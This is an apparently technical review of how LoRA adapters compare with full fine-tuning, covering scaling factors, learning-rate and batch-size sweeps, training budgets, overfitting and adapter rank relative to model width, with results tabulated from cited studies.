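Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues that the scaling factor should be α/√r instead of α/r. He proves that, as the rank grows without limit, only a factor proportional to 1/√r keeps the adapter's outputs, and the gradients passing back through it, from exploding or shrinking towards zero. He argues that with α/r, learning slows as the rank rises, and large adapters do no better than small ones. He suggests that this misled Hu and colleagues when they found that rank 64 did no better than very low ranks on GPT-3.

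The disagreement with the first-step argument depends largely on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the factor in front of BA scales both the size of B's update, through the gradient, and B's effect on the output. The contributions of the r pieces add up, so the effect of the first step is proportional to the factor squared times r, which stays constant as r changes if the factor is 1/√r. Adam rescales the gradient, which removes the factor's effect on the size of B's update. The effect of the first step is then proportional to the factor times r, which stays constant if the factor is 1/r.

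In his main experiments, Kalajdzievski used AdamW to fine-tune Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction-following examples at six ranks from 4 to 2048, always with a learning rate of 0.00005. All ranks reached a similar loss when the adapter's output was scaled by α/r, but higher ranks reached a lower loss when it was scaled by α/√r. Replacing α/r with α/√r multiplies the scaling factor by about 45 at rank 2048 but only doubles it at rank 4, so the large adapters made much larger first updates. Some or all of their improvement could come from those larger updates.

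He tested one version of this explanation by sweeping the learning rate for a standard rank-4 adapter, and no rate made it perform as well as the high-rank adapters with the new factor. This is good evidence that the extra rank was useful, but a standard rank-2048 adapter might have done just as well at a higher rate. The smaller gradients he measured at high rank under α/r don't show whether it would have, because AdamW compensates for small gradients.

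In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) treat both factors in one theory. They ask which learning rate keeps the adapter's effect on a layer's output from exploding or vanishing as the rank r and width d grow. They also consider initializing B randomly and A at zero, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In the table, the multiplier is the coefficient of BA, ignoring constants.

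| Setup | How the best rate changes with rank | How it changes with width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random, multiplier 1 | falls as 1/√r | falls as 1/√d |
| A random, multiplier 1/√r | falls as 1/r^(1/4) | falls as 1/√d |
| A random, multiplier 1/r | stays the same | falls as 1/√d |
| B random, multiplier 1 | stays the same | falls as 1/d |
| Full fine-tuning | has no rank | falls as 1/d |

With a constant multiplier, an adapter with four times the rank needs half the learning rate. With Kalajdzievski's factor, the best rate depends less on rank, but it should still fall by a factor of nearly 5 between rank 4 and rank 2048. A comparison of ranks at one fixed learning rate is therefore safest with the standard 1/r multiplier.

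The theory treats a single adapted layer and a single training example, and it replaces Adam with a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. These are strong simplifications, but the experiments still followed the predicted pattern on language, vision and image-generation models, and in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for correct answers. Chen, Villar and Hayou tried learning rates spaced a factor of two apart. Where the theory predicts that the best rate does not depend on rank, the best rates at different ranks were mostly within a factor of two of each other. The best rate fell as rank rose where the theory predicts a decline, with small exceptions.

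### A tenfold ratio without a theory

Thinking Machines made the largest direct measurement of the two methods' best learning rates. Its researchers swept the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models, all trained on the same instruction-following dataset. They then fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the model's width and family, with an extra multiplier for LoRA. In the best fit, LoRA's rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. They also allowed this ratio to vary with width but found no such variation. The ratio was also about 10 in their reinforcement learning experiments.

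For short runs the ratio may be nearer 15, because B is still small for much of the run and LoRA learns slowly during that phase. The company calls this evidence preliminary, and the evidence that the higher ratio helps in runs of under about 100 steps is anecdotal.

Nobody has satisfactorily explained why the ratio is near 10. Thinking Machines tried to derive it by treating a full-rank adapter as equivalent to full fine-tuning, which gives a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α. With α at 32, the predicted ratio is 32 at width 2048 and 64 at width 4096. Both are too large, and the measured ratio doesn't grow with width. A table in the later theory of Chen, Villar and Hayou also implies growth. In the usual setup, the ratio should increase with the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width should double it. The 14-model fit shows no growth, but it may be too coarse to detect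 it, because the researchers scored each candidate formula by the loss it would lead to, and the loss changes little near the best rate.

Chen, Villar and Hayou show that the tenfold ratio comes from the usual setup, not from low-rank adapters in general. When they initialized B randomly and used a multiplier of 1, the best learning rate for LoRA was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning on most of their models. The exception was RoBERTa-large, where full fine-tuning worked best at a slightly lower rate. They prove only that the two best rates scale with width in the same way, which is necessary but not sufficient for the rates to be equal.

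### Handicapping the adapter or the baseline

The simplest mistake is to train the adapter at a learning rate that suits full fine-tuning. If the tenfold ratio holds, that is a tenth of the adapter's best rate. In one sweep from *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), rank-128 LoRA adapters on Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, averaged 20.5% on two sets of mathematics problems at the best rate and 13.2% at a tenth of it. That seven-point shortfall could easily be mistaken for a limit on what the adapter can learn.

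The opposite mistake is to sweep the learning rate for the adapter but run full fine-tuning once at a default rate. This is tempting because full fine-tuning takes more compute and the adapter is often the method being studied. The tuned adapter is then compared with a baseline that may be well below its own best, in which case a match shows only that the adapter equals a badly trained model. Using the same grid of rates for both methods can have the same effect if the grid includes the adapter's best rate but leaves out the lower rates that full fine-tuning needs.

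*Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (He, 2024) shows how using a single learning rate can also distort conclusions about adapter size. T5-3B, an older model with 3 billion weights, was fine-tuned on 707 tasks described in natural language and tested on 119 new ones. The scores measure word overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 100.

| LoRA rank | Rate 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
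| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| 64 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| 128 | 40.8 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| 256 | 40.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| 512 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 0.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, rank 512 scores 47.1 and rank 8 scores 43.0, but at 0.0005 rank 512 scores only 23.2 and rank 8 scores 44.3. An experimenter who tried only the lower rate would conclude that large adapters are clearly better, while one who tried only the higher rate would conclude that a tiny adapter is enough and that extra parameters do harm. With the best rate for each, rank 512 leads by 47.1 to 44.8, a little over half the gap at 0.0001. The very low scores at high rates come from unstable runs, some of which produced models that wrote nothing.

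The best learning rate falls tenfold, from 0.001 at rank 8 to 0.0001 at rank 512. This drop is larger than the standard α/r multiplier should produce. It is close to the eightfold drop that Chen, Villar and Hayou predict for the same increase in rank when the multiplier is constant. The paper reporting these runs does not give their α, but in a second experiment it sets α equal to the rank, which makes the multiplier 1.

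Full fine-tuning scored 47.8 at its best, so the rank-8 adapter trails by 4.8 points at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 3.0 at its own best rate. Both gaps are uncertain because the rank-8 adapter did best at the highest rate tried and full fine-tuning did best at the lowest, 0.00001. Either might have scored higher outside the range tested. A rate of 0.00001 is plausible for full fine-tuning, since it is one tenth of the best rate for the large adapters, but the sweep did not test whether 0.000005 would have been better.

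### Fixed rates in the LoRA literature

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers proposing improved versions of LoRA to find out how common these problems are. Forty-six reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many papers that did tune gave only the best result, so readers cannot tell whether the range of rates was wide enough for each method.

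Lee and colleagues then ran standard LoRA and nine of the improved versions over a wide range of learning rates. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on mathematics, all ten finished within 0.84 percentage points of each other at their best rates. They tested five of the ten on three larger models of up to 13 billion weights, on mathematics and in one case also on programming. The largest difference in any of these comparisons was 1.8 points, though it reached 2.2 in further tests at other ranks. Some of the original papers had claimed much larger gains, including a 37% improvement on common-sense reasoning for one version.

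Comparing PiSSA with standard LoRA shows how a fixed learning rate can make one method wrongly appear better. PiSSA differs from standard LoRA mainly in its starting values, which it takes from the largest components of the pretrained weight matrix. The scores are Gemma-3-1B's average accuracy on mathematics problems over three runs.

| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
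| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.0002, a common choice for LoRA, PiSSA scores more than three points higher than LoRA, but at 0.0011 it scores more than four points lower. The two methods' best scores, 20.7 and 20.5, differ by about as much as one would expect from the choice of seeds.

Lee and colleagues trace the differences in the best learning rate to the curvature of the loss at the start of training. Where the loss curves more sharply, a large step can overshoot the minimum, so the rate needs to be lower. On Qwen3-0.6B, the sharpest curvature for PiSSA was about ten times that of standard LoRA, and its best rate was ten times lower. The match is looser for other versions, two of which had up to 100 times the curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

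Lee and colleagues ran ten adapter methods but not full fine-tuning, so their results don't directly show whether an adapter can match it. They show that an untuned learning rate can create differences larger than most of those that matter in a claim of parity, and that most authors in this field have not ruled this out. Adapter methods that differ only in their starting values need rates ten times apart, and full fine-tuning differs from LoRA in more than its starting values.

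### A gap that closed after a search

Alderete and colleagues tested directly how tuning affects the comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning. They used two Ettin models, each with 400 million weights, to label users' chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. One is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can also generate text. They trained each model for one pass over about 29,000 labelled prompts, with 15 seeds per method in the main comparison. The rank-16 adapters covered every linear layer and had 8.1 million parameters, about one fiftieth of the number updated in full fine-tuning. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

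The first comparison used conventional learning rates from earlier work, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, which already allow for the tenfold ratio. A search on the encoder then tried six rates for each method, from one eighth to five times the conventional rate, with five seeds at each. The second comparison used the rates that performed best on a validation set.

| Encoder | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning | 90% interval | Result at a 2-point margin |
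| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional rates | 82.6 | 84.6 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | inconclusive |
| Searched rates | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | equivalent |

A clear lead for full fine-tuning became a slight lead for LoRA, small enough that the two methods count as equivalent even at a one-point margin. LoRA's improvement accounts for about three quarters of the change. On the validation set, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its conventional rate than at its best rate, while the same difference for full fine-tuning was only 0.2 points. LoRA was also much more sensitive to high rates. At five times the conventional rate, its score fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning's fell only to 83.2%.

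Full fine-tuning scored slightly lower on the test set at its searched learning rate than at its conventional one, but the search did not create the match by weakening this baseline. Full fine-tuning at the conventional rate leads LoRA at its searched rate by only 0.18 points, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

The high conventional rate also made LoRA's scores vary more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 0.65 at the searched rate. Poor tuning can therefore hide a match both by lowering the adapter's average score and by widening the interval around it.

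For each method, the best rate was a quarter of the conventional one, so the ratio between the two methods' rates was still ten. The conventional rates were too high for both, but only LoRA's results suffered. One possible reason is the scaling factor. Alderete and colleagues used Kalajdzievski's α/√r with α at 64, which gives a multiplier of 16. The more common settings, used by Thinking Machines, give a multiplier of 2 at the same rank. If A started at the usual size, the adapters' first updates were eight times as large as the same learning rate would produce with those settings. A sweep is therefore needed even when a rate can be copied from another paper or estimated by multiplying a known rate by ten.

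On the decoder, where they did not search over learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.75 points when a small added layer produced the label and by 2.65 when the model wrote the label as a word. When they trained the model to write the label followed by a one-sentence reason, LoRA scored 82.7% and full fine-tuning 82.6%. The reason comes after the label, so it cannot influence the label at test time, but training on it raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points.

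To see why, they trained LoRA with other text in place of the reason. One fixed sentence of the same length produced no gain. Reasons written for other prompts kept 42% of the gain, or 60% if the other prompt had the same label. So length alone does not explain the gain, and part of it depends on the reason's content about the particular prompt. But LoRA without reasons scored 1.7 points higher when they halved its learning rate, and they did not retrain LoRA with reasons at the lower rate. Some of the 4.0 points may again come from a badly tuned baseline.

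The equivalence result covers one encoder, small by current standards, on one classification task with one training set. Alderete and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, and only after the main experiment, though they fixed the plan and the margin for the second comparison in advance. The study is strong evidence that an untuned rate can create a two-point gap. It does not show whether tuning would close the gaps other researchers have found on harder tasks, such as programming.

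### What a fair sweep requires

A sweep has found the best learning rate only if performance gets worse on both sides of it. When the best score is at the edge of the grid, as it was for both full fine-tuning and the rank-8 adapter on T5-3B, the experimenter should extend the grid until the peak lies inside. Since the two methods peak at different rates, each needs its own range. Alderete and colleagues searched the same multiples of each method's conventional rate, and both peaks fell inside the grid.

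The spacing between the learning rates tried also matters. In the Gemma-3-1B sweep, LoRA scored roughly 0.7 points lower when the rate was about 1.8 times too high or too low, and 2.9 points lower when it was 3.2 times too low. If the rates are a factor of ten apart, the best rate can be a factor of 3.2 from the nearest one tried, so the spacing alone can produce a gap of several points. Spacing the rates a factor of two or three apart is safer, at least near the peak.

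As with checkpoints, the experimenter should choose the learning rate on validation questions and report the score on different ones. In an earlier search, Alderete and colleagues compared learning rates for LoRA on the test set and found apparent gains of 1.0 to 1.3 points. They calculated that picking the best rate this way could produce a gain of 1.0 points by chance alone, so they discarded the search and moved to the validation set.

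Each method should also have the same tuning budget, meaning the number of configurations tried before reporting the best. Alderete and colleagues cite *Show Your Work* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019), which found that the ranking of two models can depend on how many configurations each is allowed. In the T5-3B comparison, LoRA had 30 configurations, from six ranks and five learning rates, while full fine-tuning had five. If all configurations were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five would exceed the true level by 1.2 points on average, and the best of 30 by 2.0. LoRA would gain 0.8 or 0.9 points from the extra attempts alone, which is more than the 0.7 points by which it trailed. Real configurations are not equally good, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. Scoring the chosen configuration on fresh questions with new seeds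 removes most of the luck.

Equal tuning budgets are hard to define because LoRA has more settings to tune. If the experimenter searches over the adapter's rank, α and learning rate, full fine-tuning should get as many attempts, spent on a finer grid of learning rates or on settings such as weight decay. A claim about a particular rank requires a learning-rate sweep at that rank. The same applies to each batch size and run length, which also shift the best learning rate.

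Experimenters skip learning-rate sweeps for full fine-tuning mainly because they take so much compute. In the setup Chen, Villar and Hayou describe, with B initialized randomly and a multiplier of 1, the experimenter can sweep the rate with LoRA and use the best value as a starting point for full fine-tuning. LoRA needed less than half the memory in one of their tests. The best rates for the two methods match only approximately, so a claim of parity still requires full fine-tuning runs at a few rates on either side of that value to show that the baseline is at its best.

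## Unequal training budgets

Even when both methods have well-chosen learning rates, one may receive more training than the other. Experimenters can hold the training budget equal in at least five ways:

- Equal examples: both methods process the same number of training examples, counting repeats.
- Equal steps: both make the same number of updates to their trained parameters.
- Equal epochs: both make the same number of passes over their training set.
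- Equal compute: both perform the same amount of arithmetic.
- Training to convergence: each method runs until its score on separate validation questions stops improving, however long that takes.

If LoRA and full fine-tuning use the same training set and batch size, then equal epochs, equal examples and equal steps are equivalent. Otherwise they can differ a lot. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes its comparison of the two methods as using identical data. But LoRA was trained for about 1.1 epochs on 675 hours of audio, and full fine-tuning for two epochs on 1,367 hours, nearly four times as much audio in total. The word error rate was 25.60% for full fine-tuning and 26.28% for LoRA, and the extra audio could account for some or all of that difference.

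### How much arithmetic an adapter saves

Equal steps do not mean equal compute, because a LoRA step takes less arithmetic. Thinking Machines derives the saving by counting multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) for a single token and a single square weight matrix W with d rows and d columns. Full fine-tuning does three things with this matrix:

1. It multiplies the layer's input by W to get the output, which takes d² multiply-adds.
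2. It multiplies the gradient arriving from later layers by W, transposed, to pass it back to earlier layers. This takes another d².
3. It combines that gradient with the input to work out how each entry of W should change, which takes d² again.

The total is 3d². LoRA never changes W, so it skips the third operation and spends 2d² on the frozen matrix. It also has to do all three operations for A and B, which have d × r entries each. That adds 3dr for each matrix, so the total is 2d² + 6dr. Dividing by 3d² gives

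LoRA's compute per step / full fine-tuning's compute per step = 2/3 + 2r/d

At width 4096 and rank 16, LoRA needs 33.9 million multiply-adds and full fine-tuning 50.3 million, a ratio of 0.67. An adapter that matches full fine-tuning after the same number of steps has used a third less compute. With that compute, full fine-tuning would have completed only 67% of the steps, so the adapter would normally be ahead in a comparison at equal compute. The saving shrinks as rank grows: the ratio is 0.79 at rank 256, and the saving disappears at rank 683, one sixth of the width.

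This count leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens with each other. Both methods do the same amount of it, so the ratio is closer to 1 on long texts. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) claims that LoRA adds arithmetic in training as well as in use, and that any gain in speed comes from sending less data between processors. LoRA does add slightly to the arithmetic in the first operation, bringing it to d² + 2dr. But for the whole training step, the claim conflicts with the count above unless the software computes the gradient for the frozen matrix anyway or the rank is very high.

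LoRA can take as long to train as full fine-tuning even though it does less arithmetic. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, timed both methods on a server with eight H200 processors. Full fine-tuning did about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token, as the derivation predicts, but a step took almost the same time with either method. Their setup split even the smallest models across all eight processors, which left much of the hardware's capacity unused. If the two methods had matched after equal steps on that server, they would also have matched at almost equal training time, although LoRA needed much less memory.

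### Different winners on the same task

An experiment in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) shows how much the choice of budget can matter. Qwen3-0.6B learned to choose the next step of a proof in artificial logic problems. A problem's difficulty depends on its lookahead, which is how far ahead the model must search. Training moved to the next stage, with harder problems, once the model got 98% of recent ones right. The table gives the budget each adapter needed to complete a stage, as a multiple of what full fine-tuning needed.

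| Lookahead completed | Rank 8, steps | Rank 8, compute | Rank 64, steps | Rank 64, compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 2.64 | 1.88 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.07 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 96 | 1.59 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

At the last stage, full fine-tuning took fewer steps than either adapter, but both adapters used less compute. All three runs used the same batch size, so the steps column also shows how many more examples the adapters needed. The rank-8 adapter needed 56% more examples than full fine-tuning to learn the same thing, but 5% less compute. It needed much more compute than full fine-tuning at a lookahead of 64 and slightly less at 96.

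Each condition had only one seed, so a difference of 5% could easily be due to chance. The adapters also used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, 0.00005, which was probably too low for them. A learning rate sweep might have reduced the extra steps they needed.

### Short runs and long runs

Thinking Machines measured how the comparison changes during a run. It trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512, and the full models, for one epoch on Tulu 3 (instruction-following examples) and on part of OpenThoughts3 (worked reasoning problems). It swept the learning rate for every rank. For each step, it plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by then, so one curve can combine several runs.

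With full fine-tuning, the loss fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. High-rank adapters followed almost the same curve. Low- and medium-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning after that, but each further improvement took more steps. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to the adapter running out of capacity. On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be random variation.

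If a rank-4 adapter matches full fine-tuning after 200 steps, their losses may not have diverged yet. A hypothetical example shows how the result depends on the length of the run and on whether the budget is measured in steps or compute. Suppose full fine-tuning has a loss of 1.00 after 100 steps, and the loss falls by 0.10 with every tenfold increase in steps. The adapter follows the same curve up to step 1,000, after which its loss falls by only 0.05 per tenfold increase. Each adapter step uses 0.67 times as much compute as a full fine-tuning step.

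| Adapter's steps | Adapter's loss | Full fine-tuning's loss, same steps | Full fine-tuning's loss, same compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.947 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| 2,200 | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.883 |
| 10,000 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.817 |

The same pair of learning curves can favor either method, depending on when training stops and whether the methods are compared at equal steps or equal compute. If training stops at 500 steps, the methods tie at equal steps and the adapter leads at equal compute. At 2,200 steps, full fine-tuning leads at equal steps and the methods tie at equal compute, where the two compute curves cross. At 10,000 steps, full fine-tuning leads on both measures.

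Some published matches come from short runs. In a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, the AI company Hugging Face reports training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 500 steps. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on average reward during training. This supports the original finding for runs of that length, but it can't show whether the rewards would diverge later.

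The learning rate schedule also affects whether the loss partway through a run matches what a shorter run would have reached. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant, so the loss at step 1,000 is what a 1,000-step run would have produced. Many experimenters instead lower the rate towards zero over the run, and much of the improvement then comes near the end. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules for LoRA on Qwen3-8B. At their standard learning rate, the falling schedule reached a log loss about 0.045 lower than the constant one. The average difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same study was only 0.003 to 0.008, depending on model size. Comparing a finished adapter with a checkpoint from the middle of a full fine-tuning run could therefore create a gap several times larger than the real one.

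Run length can also change the best ratio between the two methods' learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples, which took 78 to 313 steps for full fine-tuning, and found that LoRA's best learning rate was typically about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, rather than ten times. This fits the suggestion from Thinking Machines that short runs need a higher ratio. But O'Neill and colleagues tested learning rates about a factor of three apart, so the true ratio could be well above or below 33.

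### Batch size

Using the same batch size for both methods can put the adapter at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines trained models with both methods on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 at several batch sizes. At a batch size of 32, LoRA's loss was slightly higher than full fine-tuning's, and the gap shrank as training went on. At larger batch sizes, the gap persisted and grew with the batch size, and raising the rank did not reduce it.

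With a large batch, LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning at every rank. According to Thinking Machines, the likely reason is that the product BA is harder to optimise than the full matrix W. The number of steps may matter too, because LoRA learns slowly at first and one epoch of 10,000 examples takes 313 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 40 at 256. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes, so an engineer can usually avoid the problem. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether a task required new knowledge, because the shortfall could be mistaken for evidence that no small adapter can learn the task. If the cause were a lack of capacity, a higher rank should reduce the shortfall.

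Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, LoRA reached about 20% accuracy at batch sizes up to 128. Its best score declined from 256 upwards, even though they swept the learning rate again at each size. They did not run full fine-tuning, whose score might have declined as well.

Their results also show that changing the batch size without changing the learning rate gives a misleading answer:

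| Learning rate for LoRA | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Best rate for each batch size | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 |

Small batches look clearly better at the lower rate and much worse at the higher rate. The three batch sizes perform practically equally when each uses its best rate.

This problem may affect *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which reports that in reinforcement learning the damage at large batch sizes depended on rank, unlike in the Thinking Machines experiment. Adapters of rank 128 and 256 learned almost nothing at batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, while low-rank adapters kept learning. As the batch size grew, training began to fail at lower ranks. A second seed gave the same result. But the runs used the same learning-rate schedule at every batch size, so the failures may come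 from a learning rate that was wrong for high ranks and not from the batch size itself.

An experimenter who varies the amount of training data should also reconsider the batch size. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) finds that the best batch size for LoRA changes with dataset size but hardly changes with rank or model size. If a researcher uses the same batch size for 1,000 examples and 100,000, the adapter may do worse on one of the two datasets for reasons unrelated to its capacity.

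### Overfitting and early stopping

A match can also come from training for too long. After many passes over a small dataset, a model starts to memorise the examples and gets worse at new questions. Full fine-tuning has more trainable parameters to memorise with. Suppose it scores 84 after two epochs but falls to 80 by epoch ten, while an adapter rises from 76 to 80 over the same period. If the experimenter trains both for ten epochs, they match, but only because full fine-tuning got worse. If both stop after two epochs, full fine-tuning leads by eight points. If the experimenter keeps the best checkpoint of each, it leads by four.

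Overfitting of this kind probably helps explain LoRA's lead on the smallest tasks in the audit by Chen, Liu and colleagues. The usual remedy is *early stopping*, which means ending the run, or going back to the best checkpoint, once the validation score stops improving. Both methods need it, because early stopping for the adapter alone can create a match. An epoch limit that suits full fine-tuning may instead cut off a slower adapter and hide a match. Alderete and colleagues trained both methods for exactly one pass over the data and scored the final weights, so neither could benefit from a lucky checkpoint, though one pass may suit one method better.

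O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one, two, four or eight epochs, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning on four datasets from business customers with 5,000 training examples each. Each length was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule. With both methods and on all four datasets, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. LoRA did not clearly protect against overfitting in this experiment. Chen, Liu and colleagues may have got different results because they used a much smaller model and, where the effect was strongest, fewer than 1,000 examples.

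Answer quality, as graded by another language model, stayed level or improved up to eight epochs, even as the validation loss got worse. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have ended these runs after about two epochs, when some models were still getting better at the task. Early stopping should use the same measure as the final comparison.

The winner also depended on the measure. In 72 one-epoch comparisons across nine models, LoRA never had a lower validation loss than full fine-tuning, but the gaps were small, and rank-64 adapters recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. On the graded answers in the longer study, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning at the same number of epochs and was clearly ahead on one dataset. The grades deserve some caution because O'Neill and colleagues had generated the training data by revising answers until they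 passed the same evaluation. A high grade therefore shows that a model learned to satisfy this grader, which may not require everything that full fine-tuning learned.

### Which budget fits which question

For an engineer, the useful comparison is how much money, time and memory each method needs to reach a given quality. An adapter that needs 50% more steps may still be the better choice if each step takes little time and memory and the data is plentiful. The engineer should measure these requirements on the hardware in question, since doing less arithmetic may not shorten the run.

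To test whether the base model already had a skill, the relevant comparison is performance as a function of the number of examples seen, because the examples could have taught the skill. If an adapter matches full fine-tuning after 200 examples, training had little opportunity to teach anything large, but after 200,000 it had plenty. Equal compute is a poor basis for this comparison because it lets the adapter see more examples, about 48% more at rank 16 and width 4096. Training to convergence shows whether the adapter can eventually match full fine-tuning, but it doesn't limit how much the adapter learns along the way.

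A training budget should count repeated examples separately from new ones. Two epochs on 5,000 examples and one epoch on 10,000 take the same number of steps and about the same compute, but the second run uses twice as many different examples. O'Neill and colleagues made this kind of comparison with LoRA. Replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered the validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%.

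The number of examples a model needs reflects its pretraining, but only as a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* fully fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. The checkpoint from step 100,000 reached a lookahead of 24 with about one ninth of the training that the checkpoint from step 1,000 needed, but it still took more than 3 billion tokens of practice problems. Pretraining made the skill much easier to learn, but after that much practice, the result is not evidence that the model could do the task before fine-tuning.

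## Rank, model width and how much an adapter can store

Even when both methods have good learning rates and equal training, an adapter can do worse than full fine-tuning because it is too small. Experimenters usually report an adapter's size as its rank, but a rank of 64 is relatively smaller in a larger model. Rank is also a poor guide to how much an adapter can store, because that depends on its total number of parameters.

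### Rank relative to width

A square weight matrix of width d holds d² numbers, and a rank-r adapter on it trains 2dr. The adapter therefore trains 2r/d times as many numbers as full fine-tuning. The table applies this ratio to rank 64.

| Width | Numbers in the matrix | Numbers in a rank-64 adapter | Share | Rank that saves nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 262,144 | 65,536 | 25% | 256 |
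| 2048 | 4,194,304 | 262,144 | 6.3% | 1,024 |
| 4096 | 16,777,216 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 2,048 |
| 8192 | 67,108,864 | 1,048,576 | 1.6% | 4,096 |

When the rank r is half the width d, the adapter has as many numbers as the d × d matrix it modifies, but it still cannot make every possible change to that matrix. Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so only r(2d − r) of the 2dr numbers are independent. At this rank, that is three quarters of d².

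The rank that matches full fine-tuning in a small model doesn't show which rank a large model needs. At width 512, a rank-64 adapter has a quarter as many parameters as the matrices it modifies. Keeping that ratio at width 8192 would require rank 1,024, but the larger model may not need the same ratio. Even at rank 64, its adapter has 16 times as many parameters per matrix, and larger models may also need smaller changes. Aghajanyan and colleagues, for example, found that RoBERTa-Large needed fewer trained dimensions than the smaller BERT-Base.

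The instruction-tuning study by He used rank 512 on two models of different widths, so the adapters differed twofold in relative size. On T5-3B, which has a width of 2048, they had half as many parameters as the matrices they modified, and the best of them came within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning. On LLaMA-2 7B, which has a width of 4096, the share fell to a quarter. LoRA averaged 38.8 points over five tests, compared with 43.4 for full fine-tuning, and scored 19.7 on programming problems, compared with 33.9. The training data and tests also changed between the two models, so the smaller share may not be the cause of the larger gap.

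### What an adapter of a given rank can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked what rank an adapter needs to turn a frozen network into an exact copy of some target network. Their argument starts with a network that only multiplies its input by one matrix after another:

1. The frozen network has L layers, so it computes the product of L matrices. The target is a single matrix.
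2. A rank-R adapter on one layer can change the product along at most R directions. Adapters on all L layers can together change it along at most R × L.
3. If the difference between the target and the frozen product has a rank of R × L or less, suitable adapters can remove it completely. This requires the matrices to be invertible, which random ones almost always are.

Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers. Zeng and Lee deal with this by dividing the frozen network into groups of layers and using each group to copy one layer of the target. For simple fully connected networks, the sufficient rank is then

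R ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of frozen network)

At width 4096, a 32-layer network can copy any 4-layer target with rank-512 adapters. Depth helps because each extra layer contributes as many directions as the adapter's rank. For transformers, there is a proof that a rank of half the width is enough to copy any target of the same size. The proof leaves out the skip connections that real transformers have, and it lets the biases change along with the adapters.

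At a rank of half the width, an adapter has as many parameters as the matrix it modifies, so this guarantee offers no saving in parameters for those matrices. The result for fully connected networks holds even when the frozen network has random weights and so no prior knowledge, though the adapters then need about twice as many parameters as the target network. A large enough adapter can therefore match full fine-tuning whatever the frozen model learned in pretraining. The required rank is lower when the frozen network is already close to the target, which is the theoretical basis for treating a match at low rank as a sign of prior knowledge.

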